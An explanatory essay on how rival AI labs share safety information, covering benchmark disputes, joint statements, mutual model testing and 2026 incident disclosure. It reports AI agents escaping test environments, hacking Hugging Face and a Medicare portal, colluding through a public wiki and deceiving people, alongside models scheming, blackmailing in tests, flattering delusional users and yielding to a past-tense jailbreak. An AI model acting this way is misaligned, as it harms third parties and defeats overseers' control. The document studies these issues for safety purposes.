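The Saudi men seem to have feared their neighbours' disapproval, and learning the true number was enough to remove much of that fear. A lab that hesitates to delay a model fears losing customers and researchers to a faster rival. Learning that the rival is worried too doesn't remove this fear unless the rival also delays. As the payoff examples showed, trust can be enough for cooperation in a Stag Hunt but not in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

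Companies also have a reason to mislead each other, since a lab could profit from persuading a rival to slow down while continuing at full speed itself. A man answering an anonymous survey gained nothing by lying, and anonymity is hard to arrange among only a handful of frontier companies. A lab that waits also gives up months of revenue rather than a gift card, and a chief executive who changes their mind may still have to convince a board and investors.

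AI companies may have less misperception to correct. In another of Bursztyn and colleagues' surveys, men who often discussed the subject with friends and relatives had only small misperceptions, while those who rarely discussed it had very large ones. AI executives often discuss safety in public. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, openly disagrees with Amodei by rejecting an industry-wide slowdown, so publicising his view would only confirm the disagreement.

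Still, researchers could repeat most of the Saudi design inside the labs. They could anonymously survey technical staff on whether they would support longer tests if rivals did the same, ask them to guess how staff at other labs had answered, and publish both results. If the guesses were far too low, there would at least be a false belief to correct.

### Overstated and understated progress

Companies also form beliefs about how far ahead their rivals are, often from published test scores. These scores can mislead, as they did with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, launched in September 2026. One such test, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which an AI system has to work out the rules and goals for itself. In its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claimed that the model had reached the top of the scale with 99.9%.

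*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software around a model that determines, among other things, what the model can remember between moves. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal set-up, in which the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness lets a model use its developer's memory features, so Astra could retain its hidden reasoning from one move to the next.

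Both scores are genuine, but only the one from the Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that people widely compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol earned its score on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still an enormous improvement. Comparing scores from different harnesses could also mislead a rival. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, far below 99.9%, but it cleared every level when Nvidia built a harness for it.

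ARC Prize also stated that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and goals, while the real world is open-ended. Publishing this clarification and both scores on launch day didn't stop the misleading comparison from spreading, including in The Next Web's launch coverage, but it did let journalists correct the error later.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published before Astra's launch, argues that the official set-up understated what GPT-5.6 Sol could do. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after each action, while ARC Prize defended standard settings as the way to keep comparisons fair. People who use a model with its full memory features will care about the higher score, so ARC Prize now plans to report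 both scores.

The scores in OpenAI's launch post also changed after publication. The Next Web, citing a Fortune investigation, reports that the post first gave Anthropic's Fable 5.1 a score of 87.8% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, then changed it to 78% and later to 83%. Astra's own hallucination rate, a measure of how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Some edits favoured Anthropic, and OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI suggested that companies say what changed when they revise a published score.

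Experts can also underestimate AI. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize predicted that AI would still need more moves than people to solve unfamiliar games. Astra, using the Provider Adapter, needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, concluded from recent test results that its median expert was probably underestimating AI progress substantially.

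Overestimates and underestimates of AI progress can both weaken cooperation. A lab that overestimates a rival's lead may cut back on testing to catch up, and one that underestimates progress may put off safety work until it is too late to be useful. Advocates of cooperation therefore can't rely on exaggeration to make people more cautious, because it also gives rivals a reason to hurry.

### How much AI research does AI do?

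Beliefs about how much AI research is done by AI may soon be the most important beliefs about progress. If AI systems help build better AI systems, development could speed up sharply, and a company's rivals might have little time to react. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter, Barto et al., 2026) cites the companies' own reports. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. In September OpenAI reported that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

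These measures are hard to compare because one is a share of all work and the other is the length of a task. Even figures from one company can give very different impressions. Besides the 26%, Anthropic reported that AI wrote more than 80% of the code its developers approved in May 2026, according to *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* (정, 2026).

AI writing a large share of the code doesn't necessarily speed up research by as much. Suppose programming takes half of a researcher's time and AI does 80% of it instantly. The researcher still has to do the other half of the job and a fifth of the programming, which together take 60% of the original time. Work would go about 1.7 times as fast, or less if checking the AI's code took any time.

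Companies that measure themselves also choose what counts as "high-level supervision" and when to publish. A company might impress investors with a high figure or reassure regulators with a low one. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made the ratings behind its figure, so their mistakes could distort it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that outsiders depend almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies" and that recent transparency laws don't focus on this kind of automation.

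Lehane (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief global affairs officer in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, says that AI systems are not yet driving their own improvement without people, and that governments should develop shared ways to track progress towards that point. Chan and colleagues would require companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models improve, how they divide their research spending and whether AI influences high-stakes research decisions. If every company had to use the same definitions, rivals could at least compare 26% at one lab with 20% at another.

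### Talk of a race

Askell and colleagues warn that needlessly hostile talk about AI development may be self-fulfilling, because companies that hear their rivals will stop at nothing have more reason to cut corners first.

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race could be dangerous even if no race was under way, because it could make governments feel insecure and discourage open discussion of how to develop AI safely. They recommended presenting AI as a project for the common good instead. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that China was racing the United States to build superintelligence, and that American talk of such a race might help to create one.

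Officials in both countries talked this way in September 2026. Gulf News' *‘I am the hoax buster’* reports that President Trump said the United States must not lose an AI race with China. A day earlier, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called AI "the main battleground for global technological competition" and singled out models from Anthropic and OpenAI for their hacking abilities. Hawks in each country could quote the other's leaders as proof that their own country had to go faster.

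However, a dangerous belief in a race can still be true. Chen was reacting to models with real hacking abilities, and American labs do compete fiercely. It is also hard to show that talk of a race makes companies hurry, because the talk and the hurrying both tend to increase when competition intensifies. The case for milder language is therefore mostly theoretical, but executives would lose little by adopting such language. Altman did so when he wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

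### When rivals' scientists sign the same text

Joint statements can create the common knowledge that North and South lacked. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI and comparing its urgency with that of pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed it. Afterwards, none of them could plausibly believe the others had never considered the danger. But the statement included no proposals for what anyone should do, which probably made it easier to sign.

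Chan and his 21 co-authors were much more specific in September 2026. The co-authors included OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, Microsoft's Eric Horvitz, Meta's Dawn Song, and the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The group warned of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems doing AI research would compress years of progress into months or less. Thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, and companies could add the equivalent of millions more by running copies of an AI system in parallel. Those systems could then help build better successors.

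The co-authors asked governments to place auditors inside frontier companies, set safety requirements for further development and consider limiting how fast capabilities grow. Rivals can learn more from this than from the 2023 sentence, because it shows which restrictions senior scientists at competing labs think governments should prepare.

The scientists' signatures don't show that their employers would accept the measures they endorsed. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) notes that the scientists from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed in a personal capacity. Song's signature doesn't commit Meta, whose chief executive opposes a slowdown. Employees of several labs have also signed an open letter on pacing, but that doesn't show that their employers would accept it.

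A joint statement can also make a disputed view look settled. InfoCom reports that its co-authors listed reasons why an explosion might not happen, including limited computing hardware, tasks that are hard to automate and diminishing returns from research. Hinton and Bengio are two of the three researchers often called the "godfathers" of modern AI. The third, Yann LeCun, did not take part, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 researchers, found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than lab staff were. This may be because lab staff know more about the newest systems, or because they share the enthusiasm of the people around them.

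### Marketing, hoaxes and candour

When an AI company warns that its product is dangerous, it also advertises how powerful the product is. A model that might help bring down a power grid also sounds capable of a great deal of office work, which may attract investors. Listeners therefore have some reason to discount even sincere warnings.

Trump went further in a series of posts on 14 September 2026. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports that he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Jensen Huang of Nvidia agreed with him that there was too much alarmism. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* quotes a narrower reading from Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, who said the hoax was the claim that everyone would be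 dead in ten years.

Trump's question raises a problem for the theory that the warnings are marketing, since companies rarely advertise by asking for costly restrictions. A cynic could answer that large companies welcome rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Lehane tries to answer this objection by proposing that the strictest rules apply only to the few well-funded labs with the most capable systems, not to startups. The cynic's case would be much stronger if OpenAI lobbied to exempt itself.

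Evan Greer of the campaign group Fight for the Future said in a statement that Truthout reprinted that people can't really trust anything "these self-interested billionaires" say, but should take seriously that their technology is dangerous. This is a sensible way to treat executives' warnings. A speaker's motives are a reason to look for independent evidence, and a warning is more credible when the company gives something up because of it, for instance by delaying a model or letting outsiders check its claims.

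Being candid about progress may also speed up rivals. When Anthropic reports that AI does a quarter of its research, it tells every competitor that the approach works. Similarly, Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead into a decisive one, and that warning may convince a government that it has to get there first. To reduce this danger, they propose international agreements that would let countries slow down without fear of falling behind.

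Companies can reduce the problem by giving regulators the sensitive details in confidence and publishing only what rivals need to trust them. But secrecy is also risky, because a lab that hears nothing from its rivals may assume the worst. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, races were usually safer when competitors knew each other's capabilities.

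## What safety research do rival companies do together?

Researchers who work with a rival's staff learn what the rival is working on and how seriously it takes the risks, so both companies guess less about each other. The results of joint research can also make careful development cheaper, which can lead a company to choose it even if it trusts its rivals no more than before.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, a company did better by defecting whatever its rival did. Suppose the two companies then develop a faster way to test models. A company that tests while its rival doesn't now falls less far behind, so it gets 2 instead of 0. A company that skips the tests while its rival runs them saves less time, so it gets 7 instead of 9. Each company still gets 8 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. The formula now gives a threshold of 1 / (1 + 1), so each company will cooperate if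 it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so.

Rival companies can pay into a common fund for outside researchers, which requires hardly any contact between them. They can also share datasets and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), and their researchers can write papers together. Testing each other's models takes more trust, because a rival might find embarrassing weaknesses and publish them.

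### Joint papers and shared tests

One of the most influential joint papers is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind. They wanted to train AI systems to pursue goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down. In one experiment, a person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the clip that looked more like a backflip. A program learned to predict these choices and rewarded the robot for movements the person was likely to prefer. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took the person less than an hour.

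AI companies later used the same approach to train chatbots to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. This made the chatbots safer but also much better products, which probably intensified the commercial race. A company that publishes a method like this can't control whether its rivals use it to improve safety or to build better products.

In July 2025, researchers from several labs published a paper about reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. According to OpenAI's summary (2025), the paper argues that this is a fragile but effective way to understand possible scheming.

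Sharing a test takes less coordination than writing a paper together. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) mentions several tests that Anthropic has worked to release for other developers. One of them, SHADE-Arena, gives a model an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and measures how often it completes both without a second model detecting the harmful one. Any lab can run the test on its own models and keep the results private. Shared tests reduce the work of safety testing, but they do little for trust unless companies also publish their scores.

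### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The members have agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses, and the Forum has also supported research since its first year.

In October 2023 the Forum announced the AI Safety Fund, with more than $10 million from the four founding companies and several philanthropists, including former Google head Eric Schmidt and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The Fund gives grants to researchers outside the companies, and at first it focused on better ways to test models for dangerous abilities. Its starting sum roughly equalled one year's reported budget for the American government's testing centre, and was far less than the yearly budget of Britain's AI Security Institute.

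Outside researchers funded by AI companies are freer than company staff to publish results the companies dislike, although they may hesitate to offend companies that could fund their next project. These grants do less than joint research to build trust between the companies, because the companies' own researchers don't have to work together.

The Forum also publishes technical reports, including a series begun in 2025 on safety frameworks. These frameworks are company policies that set the safeguards required as AI models reach different levels of dangerous ability. The reports explain how to measure such abilities, choose safeguards and work with outside assessors. They can help new companies avoid repeating others' mistakes, but they mostly describe existing practice.

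### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. They published the results on 27 August. OpenAI called the testing the first major exercise of its kind between labs.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six models were already public, and OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5.

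Each company used the other's API, the connection through which outside programmers use a model, and relaxed some safety filters on its own models that would have interfered with the tests. The results therefore apply to the models themselves, not to products such as ChatGPT, which can have extra protections. Anthropic left out tests that required access to a model's private reasoning, and it couldn't include OpenAI's o3-pro because that model wasn't compatible with Anthropic's software. The companies shared their results with each other before publication to avoid major misunderstandings.

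#### What OpenAI found

The two companies' models differed most in how they handled facts they didn't know. OpenAI asked them factual questions without letting them search the web. The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused far less often and made more false statements. On one test, both Claude models refused about a third of the history questions, but Opus 4 refused 62% of the music questions and Sonnet 4 refused 81%. Of the music questions they answered, Opus 4 got half right and Sonnet 4 got a quarter right.

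On that test, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers. Suppose one model answers 90 questions out of 100 and gets 45 right, while another answers 30 and gets 15 right. The first is more useful to someone who checks the answers, but someone who doesn't check them is left with 45 wrong answers instead of 15. OpenAI considers a refusal better than a wrong answer, but also says that so many refusals limit a model's usefulness. The difference matters less in everyday use, because the models answer nearly all such questions correctly when they can search the web.

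OpenAI also tried to jailbreak the models, which means using cleverly worded prompts to get past their safeguards. It rewrote each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways. The Claude models were most vulnerable to questions about the past. When a prompt asked which tactics for promoting racism had been most effective "in the past", both Claude models gave a list, while o3 and o4-mini did not.

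The Claude models scored slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini on this test, but after reading many of the answers, OpenAI's researchers attributed most of the gap to errors by the grading program. In one example, a simulated landlord who despised disabled people and babies asked how to turn them away without saying so. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria for choosing tenants and explained that the landlord had to accept applications from everyone qualified, but the program marked this answer as a failure.

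To test for scheming, OpenAI worked with Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, to build 13 scenarios that tempted a model to misbehave and then lie about it. One scenario gave the model an impossible programming task to see whether it would falsely claim success. OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 schemed least, and the two companies' models barely differed on average. But OpenAI had developed nearly all the scenarios by looking for weaknesses in its own smaller reasoning models, so the tests may have missed weaknesses specific to Claude.

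#### What Anthropic found

Anthropic relied mainly on an AI agent, built on Claude, that posed as users with difficult or dangerous requests and held thousands of long conversations with the models. Claude Opus 4 then scored the conversations without seeing which model had taken part, except in rare cases where the model identified itself.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped most readily with misuse. When their instructions encouraged them to comply, they helped simulated users who asked for drug recipes, bomb-making instructions or advice on planning terrorist attacks. A direct request was usually enough. Opus 4 did many of the same things but resisted more. Sonnet 4 and o3 were the most cautious, although o3 did no better than the Claude models in a second set of tests, in which another AI agent chose its own approach.

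Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement and praise. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were especially likely to encourage users who seemed delusional. They typically first suggested that the user seek help, then supported the apparent delusions a few messages later. o3 also sometimes failed, as when a simulated cancer patient claimed that an oncologist was poisoning them and it gave detailed advice on collecting evidence without raising the possibility of paranoia.

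Bowman and colleagues warn that the absolute scores for misuse and sycophancy mean little, because they depend heavily on the 250 scenarios Anthropic chose to start the conversations. The o3 model was clearly too cautious in about 4% of the conversations, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4, so it was more likely to refuse a harmless request in a risky setting. But it was much less likely than Sonnet 4 to refuse a factual question. In fictional scenarios that tempted models to blackmail someone, o3 did so 9% of the time and o4-mini 1%. Anthropic had to alter the scenarios for these two models, so their figures aren't comparable with those of the others.

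Some of Anthropic's methods put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. Models had to use tools through ordinary text, which suited Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of all conversations. Anthropic thinks this complicated its most elaborate tests, such as those for deception, but did not substantially change the results for misuse and sycophancy.

#### What the companies changed

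The two reports contain many warnings against ranking the companies but no serious disagreement over the findings. OpenAI replied that the problems Anthropic had found generally matched its own research priorities. It added that GPT-5, launched in early August, was substantially better on sycophancy, false answers and misuse. Anthropic reported that its next model, Claude Opus 4.1, was significantly better on misuse and moderately better on sycophancy. The company had also changed Claude's standing instructions in ways that should reduce sycophancy.

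The exercise may have caused little of this, since GPT-5 came out about a month after the tests ended, too soon for them to have shaped most of its training. The companies probably learned more about their tests than about their models. OpenAI found that its grading program made more mistakes on Claude's answers than on those of its own models, a problem it might have missed by testing only its own. Anthropic said the work revealed many ways to improve its evaluations.

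### A binding agreement that may never have taken effect

OpenAI and Anthropic later considered a more formal arrangement, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) describes a legally binding contract that would have let each company test the other's commercial models through an API, provided the tester kept none of the other's data. It would have covered only models already on sale, as in 2025.

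News reports disagree about whether the deal survived. Rai describes negotiations that were still going on in September 2026. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, says the companies abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons", quoting a second-hand account. 정, summarising The Information's report for the South Korean broadcaster SBS, says the lawyers were finalising the contract early in 2026. One person who knew about the talks said it was unclear whether the companies had concluded it before July, when unreleased OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Both companies declined to comment. Ehsan's claim that they abandoned the deal is plausible but unconfirmed.

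Ehsan suggests that legal risk makes such testing deals unstable. If a rival warns a company in writing that its model is dangerous and the company releases it anyway, injured people can use the warning in court. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer that no one write it. But the same risk would make the tests effective, because a company would have more to lose by ignoring a warning. Ehsan concludes that testing should be compulsory so that companies can't avoid the written record by opting out.

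### Musk's proposal for testing before release

In July 2026, Elon Musk suggested that the leading AI labs review each other's models before release and hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security, with the government stepping in only as a last resort (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). At a conference in September, he said he wanted xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies to let competitors run safety tests on their models, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*. He admitted that the system might not be perfect but thought it would be far more likely to find problems.

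Musk himself said the rival labs had not agreed. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months", according to Ehsan. Altman has instead supported Amodei's proposal for independent evaluators inside each company.

Rivals would be unusually knowledgeable examiners, but they would have a stake in the results. A lab could exaggerate a danger to delay a competitor's launch, or go easy on a competitor that was about to examine the lab's own model. Testing before release would also show rivals how capable the next model was and roughly when to expect it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, this kind of knowledge can lead close competitors to sacrifice safety. An independent evaluator could run many of the same tests without revealing anything to rivals.

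Less formal cooperation continued in the meantime. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). Chris Lehane of OpenAI said this had been going on for several weeks (Kitson, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, 2026). The three companies are also planning a joint standards body, which they hope to launch by early 2027 (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*).

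### What joint research costs

A company that tests a rival's model learns where the model's safeguards fail, and may also learn things the rival treats as trade secrets. It could even use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, a practice called distillation. The draft contract's promise to keep no data would have addressed this, though each company would have needed a way to check that the other had complied. The risk is smaller for a model already on sale, because a competitor can usually buy access to it.

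Published research creates a different problem, because companies can use it without paying for it. Suppose a new safety method would cost $30 million to develop and be worth $20 million to each of three companies. None would develop it alone. If all three shared the cost equally, each would gain $10 million. But if two paid and the third waited for them to publish, the two would gain $5 million each and the third would gain $20 million. Each company would prefer to let the other two pay, so the method might never be developed. Mutual testing is less open to free riding because a company can stop testing for a rival that does nothing in return.

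Competition law may also limit what rivals can agree to. Amodei has worried that cooperation between leading companies could break it, according to 정.

Joint tests also take a lot of organising, and each company has to work with unfamiliar models. Bowman and colleagues therefore expect closely coordinated exercises to remain "a small part" of Anthropic's safety evaluations. They give no budget or staff numbers, but the phrase suggests that even a willing participant does most of its testing alone. They think publishing test materials for everyone to use may be easier to expand.

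If every company relied on the same published tests, however, they could all miss the same danger. Suppose three labs each have a test that misses a certain fault 20% of the time. If the tests fail independently and each lab checks the same model, all three will miss the fault in only 0.8% of cases. If the labs all use the same test and it always misses the same cases, the figure stays at 20%. Developers might also, deliberately or not, train their models to do well on a familiar test without making them safer in other situations. Companies could reduce both risks by sharing some tests and keeping others private for use on each other's models.

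## How do companies warn each other of incidents and threats?

Companies can share what goes wrong as well as what works. If a lab discovers a new way to jailbreak its model, the same method may work on its rivals' models, because they are trained in similar ways. A warning would let the rivals fix the problem before someone exploits it.

A warning may concern a vulnerability like this one, a threat such as hackers trying to steal a model, or a dangerous ability that a lab didn't expect its model to have. It may also concern an accident or a near miss, such as an AI agent leaving its test environment but stopping before it reaches anyone else's systems. A near miss like this does no harm, but the lab learns nearly as much from it as from a break-in.

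### Why a company might keep quiet

Customers and investors learn from an incident report that a company lost control of its product, and courts and regulators can use the report as written evidence. Most of the benefit of reporting goes to the company's rivals. Suppose an incident would cost a company $50 million in fines and lost business if it became public, and the company estimates a 30% chance that it will become public even without a report. Reporting would cost the company $50 million, while staying silent would cost $15 million on average.

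A government could promise not to use the report against the company. If that cut the cost of reporting to $10 million, reporting would be cheaper than staying silent. The government could instead add a $120 million penalty for concealment, which would raise the average cost of staying silent to $51 million.

Companies also have a better reason for secrecy: attackers can use a detailed account of a vulnerability that companies haven't fixed yet. Companies therefore need to share such warnings confidentially first and publish them later.

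### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum set up a channel of this kind in March 2025, when all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the most serious risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists what it covers:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or corrupted training data
- threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model
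- "capabilities of concern", such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously

Accidents have no category of their own, although a member could probably report an escaped agent as a case of worrying autonomy.

Before the agreement, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse, the Forum made sure that researchers at the other companies knew about them. Members can now also exchange unpublished material confidentially, under rules meant to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that the information goes to the teams working on the relevant risk, which may use it only for safety and security. For example, a lab that receives a collection of jailbreaks can test its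 own model with them but can't use them to advertise a rival's weaknesses. The Forum's published descriptions don't explain how a warning gets from sender to recipient or how quickly it should arrive.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols through the channel. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve harmless or harmful ends. But the update gives neither the number of warnings nor an example of one that averted a danger, so outsiders have to rely on the account of an organisation that the companies fund.

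The companies have also shared information about distillation, which is copying a model by training another one on its answers. The AI Report's *Frontier AI Leaders Unite Against Model Copying by Chinese Competitors* claims that the copy can reach 80% to 90% of the original's performance. According to a blog post called *Frontier Model Forum*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced in April 2026 that they were using the Forum to share ways of detecting copying by Chinese companies. This is probably the easiest kind of warning for rivals to share, because the company that reports the copying is the victim and all three have a commercial interest in stopping it.

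Only members can use the Forum's channel, which leaves out xAI, the Chinese labs and any outside organisation that an escaped agent might attack. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies and is exploring what it could share with governments.

### The incidents of 2026

While taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's internal agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. SC Media's commentary *Defend AI together, or fail alone* counts 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to OpenAI's August technical report.

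Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR documented the incident with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR's August report describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately but exchanged messages, about 700 of which joined the attack. It concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored and were less interested in stealing the answers. Details like these help other labs, because a lab that only guards its answer keys might not address the agents' main motive.

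At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also left a test environment and reached the real systems of three organisations. One model created a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Google and Meta had confirmed containment failures too by the end of September. Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) describes a similar incident at the British government's AI Security Institute, in which agents invented human identities to deceive people.

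The order in which the incidents happened is very different from the order in which outsiders heard about them:

| Incident | Happened | Company knew | Outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fourth test incident | January | August | September |
| Anthropic's first three test incidents | From April | By July | July |
| OpenAI's agents post messages on a German wiki | By late May | Apparently months before disclosure | September |
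| OpenAI's agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | June | August | September |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | July | July | July |

Anthropic couldn't have warned anyone about the January incident when it happened because it didn't know about it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* explains that Anthropic used AI to search 141,000 test transcripts for incidents, but the search missed some transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic found them only in August, while preparing material for METR's investigation. Better monitoring in January might have given every lab six months' notice that supposedly closed tests could be open to the internet.

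The wiki is a stronger case of a missed warning. OpenAI's agents had turned an old German-language website into a message board, and Moody writes that the company seems to have known this for many months before it became public. If OpenAI knew by early summer, it could have told other labs that agents were finding ways to communicate through public websites. That might have led them to check their own tests, though too late for the first of Anthropic's incidents. The Medicare and Hugging Face incidents were OpenAI's own, so preventing them depended more on OpenAI acting on what it knew than on companies sharing information. OpenAI has described such posting as lower-severity, "spam-like activity", which may explain why it didn't warn other labs.

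Publicity did at least make companies look for more incidents. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack prompted the wider review of its agents' activity, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that this review uncovered the Australian incident.

Long delays in disclosing incidents are common. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a list of 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which AI agents did harm that their operators hadn't intended. Manifold Security, which compiled the list, found a median of 70 days between an agent's first action and disclosure. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and only 12% identified the exact model and version. A rival that doesn't know the cause of an incident can't easily check whether it has the same problem. Manifold sells AI security, so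 it benefits from alarm about such incidents, and its list can't include those that companies have kept secret.

OpenAI told ITPro that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour and that it was developing a framework.

### Eighty-three days to an Australian mailbox

The Medicare incident shows where a warning can get stuck. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance system, and the portal, run by the agency Services Australia, publishes statistics about it. OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

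- **19 June** (18 June in California): the agent breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data.
- **12 August**: by this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident.
- **10 September**: OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for tip-offs from the public.
- **11 September**: staff find the email during a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September**: the agency confirms the vulnerability and takes the portal offline.
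- **19 September**: the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident.

OpenAI took 54 days to find the incident and another 29 to report it. The company attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, since a false alarm would waste the agency's time, but OpenAI could have sent a provisional warning in August and added details later. The portal stayed online with the same weakness for another month.

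The government was slow too. It took five days to confirm the weakness and nine to inform the prime minister's office, partly because the email went to a public mailbox and partly because officials rated the incident as low impact. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, but in a more serious incident the same delay could have caused serious harm. The Frontier Model Forum warned in May that a channel for receiving reports is of little use without staff and procedures to act on them.

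### What aviation and cybersecurity do

Airlines once had the same problem. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. They told United, which warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning TWA's.

The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names, looks for patterns and alerts the people who can fix the problem. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person who committed them reports them within ten days, but this doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The system has received well over a million reports. Nobody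 can count the crashes it has prevented. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports also can't be used to measure how common a hazard is.

This model would need changes to work for AI. NASA can hide one pilot among many thousands, but removing a lab's name from a report does little to hide its identity when there are only a handful of frontier labs. A system that took reports from individual engineers might work better, because it could at least conceal which employee filed the report.

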